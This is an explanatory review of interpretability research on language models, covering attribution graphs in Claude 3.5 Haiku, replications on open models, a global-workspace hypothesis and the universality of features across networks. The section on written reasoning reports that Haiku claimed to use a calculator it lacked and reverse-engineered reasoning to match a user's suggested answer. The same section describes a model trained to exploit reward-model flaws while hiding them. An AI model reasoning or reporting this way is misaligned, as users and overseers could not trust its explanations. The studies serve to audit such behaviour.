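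The medical case works much like the Dallas one. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku's answer was visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and promoted that answer. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku's answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. The symptoms were typical of pre-eclampsia, so the case is weak evidence about how Haiku handles harder diagnoses.

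### A rhyme chosen in advance

When Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had possible last words in mind before it began the line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues used the graph to trace "rabbit" back to the newline token between the two lines, where features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". They had expected Haiku to write most of the line with no rhyme in mind and look for a suitable word at the end, as a model that produces one token at a time could do.

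To find where these features mattered, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, one token position at a time. Only the change at the newline affected the last word.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku changed the wording to lead up to "habit" instead. This influence is better evidence of planning than the early "rabbit" features alone, because a model could represent a likely last word without using it to compose the line.

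The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. Some lines led up to the new word naturally, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", but others did not, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

The 70 per cent figure measures how well researchers can impose an ending, not how often Haiku plans one itself. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the rest, or Haiku may not always plan.

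### One antonym in three languages

In the next case study, the researchers tested whether Haiku has a separate mechanism for each language by asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs, so some shared features mattered more in one language than in another.

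The researchers treated the task as having three parts and changed each one separately:

- **Operation:** They replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **Operand:** They replaced features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
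- **Language:** They replaced the features that detect the language of the prompt. Haiku gave the same answer in another language.

These swaps are strong evidence that the languages share machinery, because features from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese. But the synonym features had to be set to six times their normal activation. The graphs also leave out an important step, in which the antonym features change where attention heads attend.

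For a broader test, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and compared the features active in each version. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If each version activates 80 features and 40 are active in both, the overlap is 40/120, or about 0.33.

The features active for the same text in different languages overlapped little near the model's input and output and more in the middle layers. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, and the difference was especially large between languages with different alphabets. English still had a special role, since multilingual features often had stronger direct connections to English output words than to words in other languages.

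### Two routes to 95

To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer and activates a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. That feature promotes answers ending in 5, and the one closest to 92 is 95.

Ameisen and colleagues first analyzed this addition case in their companion paper. To identify the features, the researchers recorded each one's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When the activations are plotted on a grid, a feature for sums near 92 forms a diagonal band, and a last-digit feature forms a repeating pattern.

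When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for its answer showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic differently. Haiku therefore gave a plausible description of how people add that didn't match its own calculation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that other studies have found similar mismatches, and investigates whether training can correct them.

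The last-digit feature was also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In one academic citation, Haiku had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. This is a surprisingly general use of a simple addition table, and testing the model only on arithmetic would not reveal it.

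### Names that Haiku recognises

Language models sometimes hallucinate, presenting false information as fact. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could not find a record of him, but for Michael Jordan it answered "Basketball".

The graphs suggest that Haiku declines to answer by default. Features that mark the text as a conversation with a user activate "can't answer" features, and features for familiar people or known answers turn those off. Activating the "known answer" features in the prompt about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, made Haiku name a sport, apparently at random. Suppressing them in the prompt about Michael Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty.

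Some tests did not fit this account. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline to answer the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than normal activations. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Haiku also made an error without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because Haiku recognised his name. Suppressing these features strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. The mechanism that normally prevents hallucinations can therefore fail when Haiku recognises a name but lacks the information to answer.

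### Written reasoning and a hidden goal

Models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer, but this text may not reflect how they reach it. In one of three examples that Lindsey and colleagues compared, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, and it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the graph could have missed one.

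In the third example, Haiku again needed to find the cosine and multiply it by 5, but this time the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, or for dividing by 5, made Haiku less likely to give 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, Haiku adjusted its reasoning to reach those too, but in the square-root problem it reached 8 whatever the user suggested.

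The researchers already suspected what they would find, so this was easier than auditing a model without knowing what to look for. The graph also did not show why Haiku attended to the user's suggestion.

The hidden-goal case used a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. The model's training data included documents about a fictional study of these flaws. Further training rewarded it for exploiting some of them and penalised it for mentioning them. It also began to exploit flaws that appeared only in the documents.

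Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. When they removed the conversation format from the same texts, it was active in only one. They had expected such features to appear only where the flaws were relevant. Suppressing this feature and several related ones greatly reduced three of the model's odd habits:

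| Request | Odd habit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Adds a second poem about writing the poem | 48% | 12% |
| List top law schools | Urges the user to report crimes by calling 9-1-1 | 42% | 6% |
| List top law schools | Urges the user to vote | 56% | 0% |

A fourth habit, adding chocolate to recipes, worked differently. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, it relied mainly on ordinary cooking features, which training seems to have linked directly to the word "chocolate". The features for flaws contributed weakly, but suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables".

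This result is encouraging for safety audits, but the goal was unusually easy to find. Documents in the model's training data described it explicitly, and the researchers had also trained their transcoder on those documents. They list finding subtler goals as an open problem.

In two further cases, on refusals and jailbreaks, Lindsey and colleagues found that several mechanisms compete to determine whether the model complies with a harmful request. They say that many of their findings surprised them and that they would not have guessed some of the mechanisms beforehand. They had not recorded their predictions, however, and acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

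### Repeating the studies on open models

Haiku's weights are private, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. They can apply the method to open models, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a library that made this easier. That August, Neuronpedia announced the *Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode.

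The joint review reports that several groups have reimplemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings. For instance, Gemma 2 2B used both the "Texas" step and the shortcut on a version of the Dallas prompt. The mechanisms in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku, and error nodes often blocked the important paths. Some of the original researchers took part in the review, so it is better evidence that the method works on other models than that independent groups agree with the conclusions.

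The two-step result does not depend on transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used neurons instead to trace how Llama 3.1 8B answers the same kind of question. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons.

How the model does addition is less settled. The joint review cites evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation, while attribution graphs show separate "lookup table" features. Both descriptions may be partly right, because transcoders can break a continuous structure into pieces, much as sparse autoencoders divide the continuous range of curve orientations in InceptionV1. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 36 and 59, but researchers have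 to compare many sums to find a general rule.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives some indirect support to the finding that Haiku does not carry the 1. It tested whether these methods could find an internal variable in other models that records the carried digit. The methods did poorly, and the paper concludes that there may be no such variable.

Automated tools have had trouble finding the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues identified by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to group and name the features in about 200 addition graphs. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to digits, plus signs or numbers in general, yet they scored well on standard tests of label quality. This failure of annotation isn't evidence against the two paths, but it shows how much the published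 account relied on skilled human interpretation.

Tests of multilingual circuits support a more limited kind of sharing between languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different mixtures of five languages. The circuits for antonyms were broadly similar across languages, but incomplete where a model gave wrong answers. When 90 per cent of the training text was English, the Arabic circuit for the opposite of "men" lacked a group of features for men and women that most of the other languages had. The Arabic circuit included this group when 50 per cent of the text was English.

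*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how models match verbs to their subjects in 29 languages. Models used more similar attention heads for two languages when both have verbs that change to agree with the subject than when at least one does not. Models therefore seem to share a mechanism when two languages require the same operation. This fits the antonym case well, since every language requires the model to get from "small" to "large".

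### Testing the planning result

The rhyme case has attracted the most follow-up work. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note that the original evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method. For example, to make a model rhyme with "sick" instead of "pain", they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with each ending and added it at a single token.

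Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. On its own, this is weak evidence of planning, because a model could determine the rhyme only at the end of the second line, by attending to the altered word. Changes at the newline, which are closer to the Haiku experiment, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished the information present at the newline from the information a model uses. Simple classifiers trained on the newline's activations predicted the coming rhyme word well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. It had almost no effect in the other models, which continued to rely on the last word of the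 first line.

Size alone can't explain the difference, since one of those models was Llama 3.1 70B. Gemma 3 27B comes closest to Haiku, but this test changed the rhyme sound, while the Haiku experiments changed a specific planned word.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, followed the Haiku procedure more closely, using cross-layer transcoders on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In three of them, he added features for a new rhyme word at the newline and let the model write the whole next line. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, the new word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the rhyme at the end barely changed. For example, a typical line after adding "around" was "Around the beach he soon found out", which kept the original rhyme.

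These features may have been the wrong ones, because Jacopin had searched for features that promote a word immediately. He therefore ran another test on Gemma 2 2B without a transcoder. He replaced all the activations at the newline with those from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The model then produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change.

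Jacopin presents this as a limit on the Haiku finding, not a refutation, because his models were far smaller. He also points out that Lindsey and colleagues tested different token positions on only one poem and did not report how strongly they changed the features. In his own experiments, the most effective strength varied by a factor of 25.

A model can select a rhyme early without that choice affecting the rest of the line. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore count something as a plan only if it causes a later word and also shapes the text leading up to it. Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study. The pair gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant".

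The largest model traced, with 14 billion weights, usually chose "an" when it was correct, while the two smallest always chose "a". Features for words like "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and removing those features made "an" less likely. This meets the researchers' definition of planning, but the model planned only one word ahead.

Researchers found much less planning in couplets. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The wording of the second line also changed, but not in a way that made the new rhyme easier to reach.

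Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They removed the last word from second lines that the models had written and asked the models to supply it without seeing the first line. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have led towards that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen had kept the first line and continued to steer the model towards the new rhyme, which may have hidden a similar effect.

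Hanna and Ameisen found signs of planning over short phrases. In larger models, some features for particular rhyme words became active slightly before the word itself. When the researchers amplified these features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "in the night".

Rhyme may also be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched small open models for other subjects with distinct features for locating a plan. It found none for computer code or cooking, although the models might still plan there in ways that the transcoders do not reveal.

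## From parts to the organisation of the whole model

Anatomists describe the parts of a body and how they connect. Physiologists explain what the parts do together, for example that the heart, veins and valves circulate the blood. Feature catalogues are a kind of anatomy. The Claude 3.5 Haiku case studies are closer to physiology because each explains how parts work together to produce an answer, but only for particular prompts. Haiku used unspoken intermediate steps, such as "Texas" in the Dallas prompt, "rabbit" in the couplet and pre-eclampsia in the medical case. The case studies don't show whether one general system handles all of these or each has its own circuit. More cases would settle this only if researchers also tested whether the cases share machinery.

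In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that there is such a system in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they studied. They describe a small set of representations that many circuits can use, alongside a much larger amount of processing that does not depend on them. Anthropic invited three commentaries on the study and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by two neuroscientists, one by four researchers who study possible consciousness in AI, and one by an interpretability researcher.

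### A hypothesis from neuroscience

The idea comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors for tasks such as vision and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action when it enters a shared workspace, which can hold very little at once and broadcasts its contents to the other processors.

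Gurnee and colleagues drew five properties from this theory. Representations in a workspace should be:

- **Reportable:** the model can name them when asked.
- **Controllable:** the model can activate them when told to think about something.
- **Used in reasoning:** they carry unspoken intermediate steps.
- **Flexible:** many different operations can use the same representation.
- **Selective:** routine processing does not depend on them.

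The researchers searched for representations with the first property, then tested whether these also had the other four. They started from a theory about brains, rather than from individual behaviours, as the Haiku study did, or from whatever happened to be in the network. All five properties concern how the model uses information, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it has experiences.

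### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

To find reportable representations, the researchers adapted the logit lens, an older tool that takes the matrix a transformer uses to score tokens at the end and applies it to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This treats every layer as if it used the same directions to represent the same things. It works fairly well near the output but less well in earlier layers.

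The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring how small changes at one layer affect the final layer. If h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at position t′, then:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. The average covers a thousand prompts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read a residual stream h_ℓ, the researchers calculate:

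readout = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the final matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that this activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

Averaging removes effects specific to one context. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score for "basketball" by 3, 2 and 1 in three contexts, and changes the score for "the" by 5, −5 and 0. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens associates the direction with "basketball". Including later positions also matters. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out in his commentary that a model looks up basketball as soon as it reads "Michael Jordan", even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

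The lens gives one direction, or J-lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points formed by adding up only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to it.

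In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they show the next token. The J-space behaves like a workspace only in the layers between these, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. At a typical position in those layers, around 25 J-lens vectors are active, and they account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

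### Testing the properties

In the first experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked highly in the readout just before the answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" vector for the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby". This is weak evidence on its own, because the lens is designed to find directions that make the model say particular words.

They therefore also extracted the model's representation of each concept without the lens, using prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of these representations. Yet swapping that part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest at equal strength did so in only 5 per cent.

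The model could also control the J-space to some extent. When the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the readout showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither number appeared in the model's output. When they told the model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the readout less often than when they told the model to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction.

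To test reasoning, they used prompts like "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The readout showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, swapping the intermediate step produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so the "spider" vector was not simply encoding the answer "8".

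The same kind of swap worked in two other situations familiar from the Haiku study. In a couplet, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" changed the end of the line from "coming fight" to "morning light". When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", replacing the English "big" with "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The swaps are the best evidence that the separate case studies belong to a larger pattern, although the couplet and the antonym are each a single example.

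The evidence for flexible use is more mixed. The same swap of "France" for "China" gave the right new capital, language and continent on different prompts. But across sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap, especially numbers. The model may handle these concepts elsewhere, or represent them in a form that vectors for single tokens do not capture.

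### What the model can do without the J-space

To test selectivity, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked what language a passage was in, and "Victor Hugo" instead of "Gabriel García Márquez" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model must therefore also represent the language outside the J-space, in a form it uses for writing.

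Information can also enter the J-space when a task requires it. The model could break lines of text at the right width with no character count in the readout. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the count appeared, and replacing it with a larger one changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

They then suppressed the J-space more broadly. At every position, across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for tokens the model was already likely to produce next. This had a much smaller effect on ordinary text prediction than on two-step reasoning, where accuracy fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression. Other tasks also divided sharply:

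| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no change | Multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact | Two-step reasoning, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, trivia questions, summaries, translation, sonnets |

Suppression also harmed answers to maths problems much less when the model wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model could then keep the intermediate results in the text instead of the J-space.

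They describe the surviving tasks as mostly automatic and the impaired ones as requiring flexible reasoning. However, they can't predict which group a new task will fall into, and they suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it does not need the J-space. That would make it true by definition that automatic tasks survive.

Some of the results may have a simpler explanation. Most of the tasks the model could still do require it to choose an option or copy some text, whereas many of the impaired ones require it to come up with its own words. Removing directions associated with words could make that harder. But this doesn't easily explain the failures in two-step reasoning, where the answers were short and the researchers had not removed the directions for the likely next tokens.

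### Where the comparison with brains holds and fails

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, find many similarities between the J-space and the workspace they describe in brains. Both make a small selection of information available for report and for many other uses, while routine processing goes on without it. As developers of the theory, they have an interest in its success, but they also identify four important differences or gaps:

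- **Sudden entry:** In brains, information enters the workspace abruptly, in an all-or-nothing way called ignition. They consider this not yet fully demonstrated in Claude.
- **Capacity:** Around 25 active vectors is far more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory.
- **Dedicated cells:** The theory predicts specialised neurons with long-range connections, but the J-space is spread over the same units as everything else.
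- **Feedback:** Loops between brain regions sustain the contents of the human workspace. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass, though its successive layers and the text it writes may partly substitute for them.

Gurnee and colleagues added experiments on the first two points after Dehaene and Naccache had drafted their comments. They gave the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed fairly smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other. When the researchers gave the model lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer, so the figure of 25 vectors probably overstates how many separate ideas the J-space holds.

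Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests from human psychology, which inspired an experiment on the model. It read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name that country in some trials and a different one in others. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers hardly affected how well it named France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different country. A purely descriptive study might never have included this comparison.

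In another invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations have privileged access to report and reasoning, and the commentators find strong evidence for this. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms, for which the evidence is suggestive. The strongest is that the model has a workspace in the theory's full sense, which would have to connect specialised modules. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that such modules exist.

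The evidence for broadcasting is also hard to interpret. In the workspace layers, the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components read from and write to J-space patterns as do so for ordinary ones. Butlin and colleagues point out, however, that the lens selects directions with large effects on later computation, so some of this influence may result from how the researchers chose the directions.

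In a broader objection, reported in the newsletter *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the writer Erik Hoel argues that the researchers dropped most of the theory's requirements and kept mainly those that naturally accompany reportability. This is a fair criticism of the name "global workspace", since modules and feedback loops are missing. It is less convincing as an explanation of the experimental results, because a direction that makes a model more likely to say "spider" need not be the one it uses to work out the number of legs. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a forum version of his commentary, Nanda credits the hypothesis with useful predictions but warns against reading too much into analysis done after the results are known.

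Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of shared working memory, whether or not it resembles a brain's. He notes that the Jacobian lens finds variables but reveals little about the algorithms that compute them. For example, when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed 21, then 42, then 49, but not how the model did each step. Gurnee and colleagues also do not know what causes information to enter the J-space. Researchers would still need to trace circuits to answer both questions.

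Nanda and two of his students also tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the multilingual results, and found a weak effect on verbal reports and moderate control over the J-space. But on two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, possibly because the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda suggests that mistakes in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain this, but for now the evidence that one system serves factual recall, planning and arithmetic comes mainly from Claude.

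## Whether the same features and circuits recur in different networks

Nanda's trouble reproducing the Claude results on Qwen raises the question of whether each finding so far holds in other networks. Biologists can learn about frogs in general by dissecting a few, because frogs are built alike. If every network had unrelated parts, the catalogue of InceptionV1 would describe only InceptionV1, and researchers would have to start again with each new model. The third claim in *Zoom In*, known as universality, is that different networks form similar features and circuits.

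Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on one network after another. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year". They compared this second case to zoology, most of which would make little sense if every species had a completely unrelated anatomy. They suspected that universality was true but called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features, such as curve detectors, in several vision networks, but had not compared the networks systematically.

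The word covers several claims, which need different tests:

| Claim | How researchers test it |
|---|---|
| Two networks represent similar information overall | Compare whole layers, for example by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other |
| They have matching features | Correlate the activations of single units on the same inputs, or match the entries of two feature dictionaries |
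| They have matching circuits | Compare the weights between matching features, or intervene on the same parts in both |
| Animal brains have matching features | Record from an animal's neurons while it looks at images |

Comparisons of whole layers have given mixed results. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reviews some studies that joined separately trained networks with little loss of accuracy and others that found very little similarity between such networks. Both findings can be right, because two networks may hold the same information but divide it differently among their neurons. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how the attention heads of a small language model respond to different kinds of token. The overall shape of the map was much the same in four training runs, although the researchers studied only one run closely and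 did not explain the differences.

### Why a correlation is not yet a match

To compare two neurons, researchers usually run the same inputs through both networks and calculate the correlation between the neurons' activations, a and b:

r = average of (a − mean of a)(b − mean of b) / (s_a × s_b)

Here s_a and s_b are the standard deviations of the two neurons' activations. The correlation is 1 if the activations rise and fall in exact proportion, even if one neuron's activations are always twice as large as the other's, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

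Two neurons can be highly correlated even if they detect different things. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a fur detector in one network and a dog detector in another. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and another 20 show other furry animals. If the fur detector is active on all 120 and the dog detector on only the 100, their correlation is 0.90. Photographs of shaved dogs or fur coats would distinguish the two detectors, but the dataset may contain very few of them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that even near-duplicate neurons within one model may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones.

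### How many neurons match

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. Almost any other comparison would involve models with larger differences in design or training, so they hoped to establish a rough upper limit on similarity. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for each neuron in one model, found the most highly correlated neuron in each of the others. Some high correlations will occur by chance among so many candidates, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer and subtracted the resulting correlations from the original ones.

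In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) beat this baseline by more than 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and about 4 per cent in the small GPT-2. The researchers say the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, but the great majority of neurons clearly had no close counterpart.

The neurons that did match were unusually easy to interpret. Many responded to one particular word, and others to a token's position in the text or to a topic. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there was a universal neuron that responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. The five models also had a common layout, even though most of their individual neurons did not match. From about the middle layer onward, neurons that promote a group of related tokens became more common, and in the last layers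 neurons that suppress such groups outnumbered them.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, found that universal neurons appear early in training and that over 80 per cent of them remain universal at later stages. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse, so the models use them.

In vision, *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight models that differed much more, including image classifiers and image generators. The researchers had a generator produce images, showed these to the classifiers, and kept pairs of neurons that were among each other's five closest matches. They typically found around 50 shared concepts, such as contours, colours and parts of objects. They also used the matches to guide image generation. When they searched for a cat image for which the generator's neurons matched a classifier's response to a photograph of a dog,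 they got a cat in the dog's pose.

These early studies left open whether larger models have more in common. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted matching neurons in pairs of language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They required each neuron to be the other's single closest match. The number of matches, R, grew with the number of neurons, N, roughly as:

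R = c × N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared neurons, so the fraction that are shared falls by 60 per cent. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number of matches did not grow steadily with network size, so the trend in trained networks is not a result of having more neurons to search.

Dravid and colleagues attribute the trend to competition for neurons. In their account, the most useful features each occupy a neuron almost alone in every network, while the rest share neurons in combinations that differ between networks. Consistent with this, the neurons that recur across networks became more selective as models grew, and responded more often to specialised material such as code. One recurring neuron in a Pythia model distinguished JavaScript from other programming languages with an accuracy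 score of 0.98 out of 1. A non-recurring neuron that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09.

Model size can't fully explain why the share of universal neurons differs between networks, because Pythia-160M is about as small as the small GPT-2 but had less than a third of its share. Matching neurons one-to-one misses any feature that both networks have but spread over several neurons, and such features may be the majority.

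### Matching dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders should help with features that are spread across many neurons. But the dictionary an autoencoder learns also depends on its random starting weights, so even two dictionaries for the same network will differ somewhat. Researchers who use dictionaries to compare two networks must account for that difference.

Estimates of this background disagreement vary widely. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of features matched between two runs for a dictionary of 512 features, 87 per cent for one of 4,096, and 54 per cent for one of 32,768. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that fewer than 4 per cent matched. The two studies used different models, dictionaries and matching rules, so a percentage of universal features means little without these details.

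*How Pruning Reshapes Features* also reports that changes to the model affected the match rate in almost the same way for every pair of runs, so the features may be reproducible as a population even when few individual features are. Gerasimov and colleagues partly solved this problem by pooling the features that reappeared most often across runs and briefly training the combined dictionary. The resulting dictionaries varied less between runs and reconstructed the activations just as well. Comparisons between networks would be more convincing if they started from dictionaries like these.

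### Matching circuits

Two networks could contain the same feature but compute it differently, so researchers have to compare weights or run interventions to show that a circuit recurs. High-low frequency detectors, which the Circuits team found by chance in InceptionV1, are an early example. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. In AlexNet, the ResNet and InceptionV3, the team found the same wiring, with inputs for fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. InceptionV1 passes these weights through a narrow intermediate step, which could by itself have made the inputs look neatly divided into two groups. However, the team found similar groups in networks without that step.

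This is close to the test Olah and colleagues had proposed, which was to find the same features in several networks and show that the same weights connect them. But they wanted to see this over several layers, and the team compared only one stage of connections. All the networks were also convolutional and trained on photographs.

The best-known recurring circuit in language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Anna Petrov" and later reaches "Anna" again. An attention head in an earlier layer has already marked each token with the one before it, so "Petrov" is marked with "Anna". At the second "Anna", the induction head attends to the token with that mark and makes "Petrov" more likely as the next word. This only requires matching tokens, so it also works on sequences that never occurred in training.

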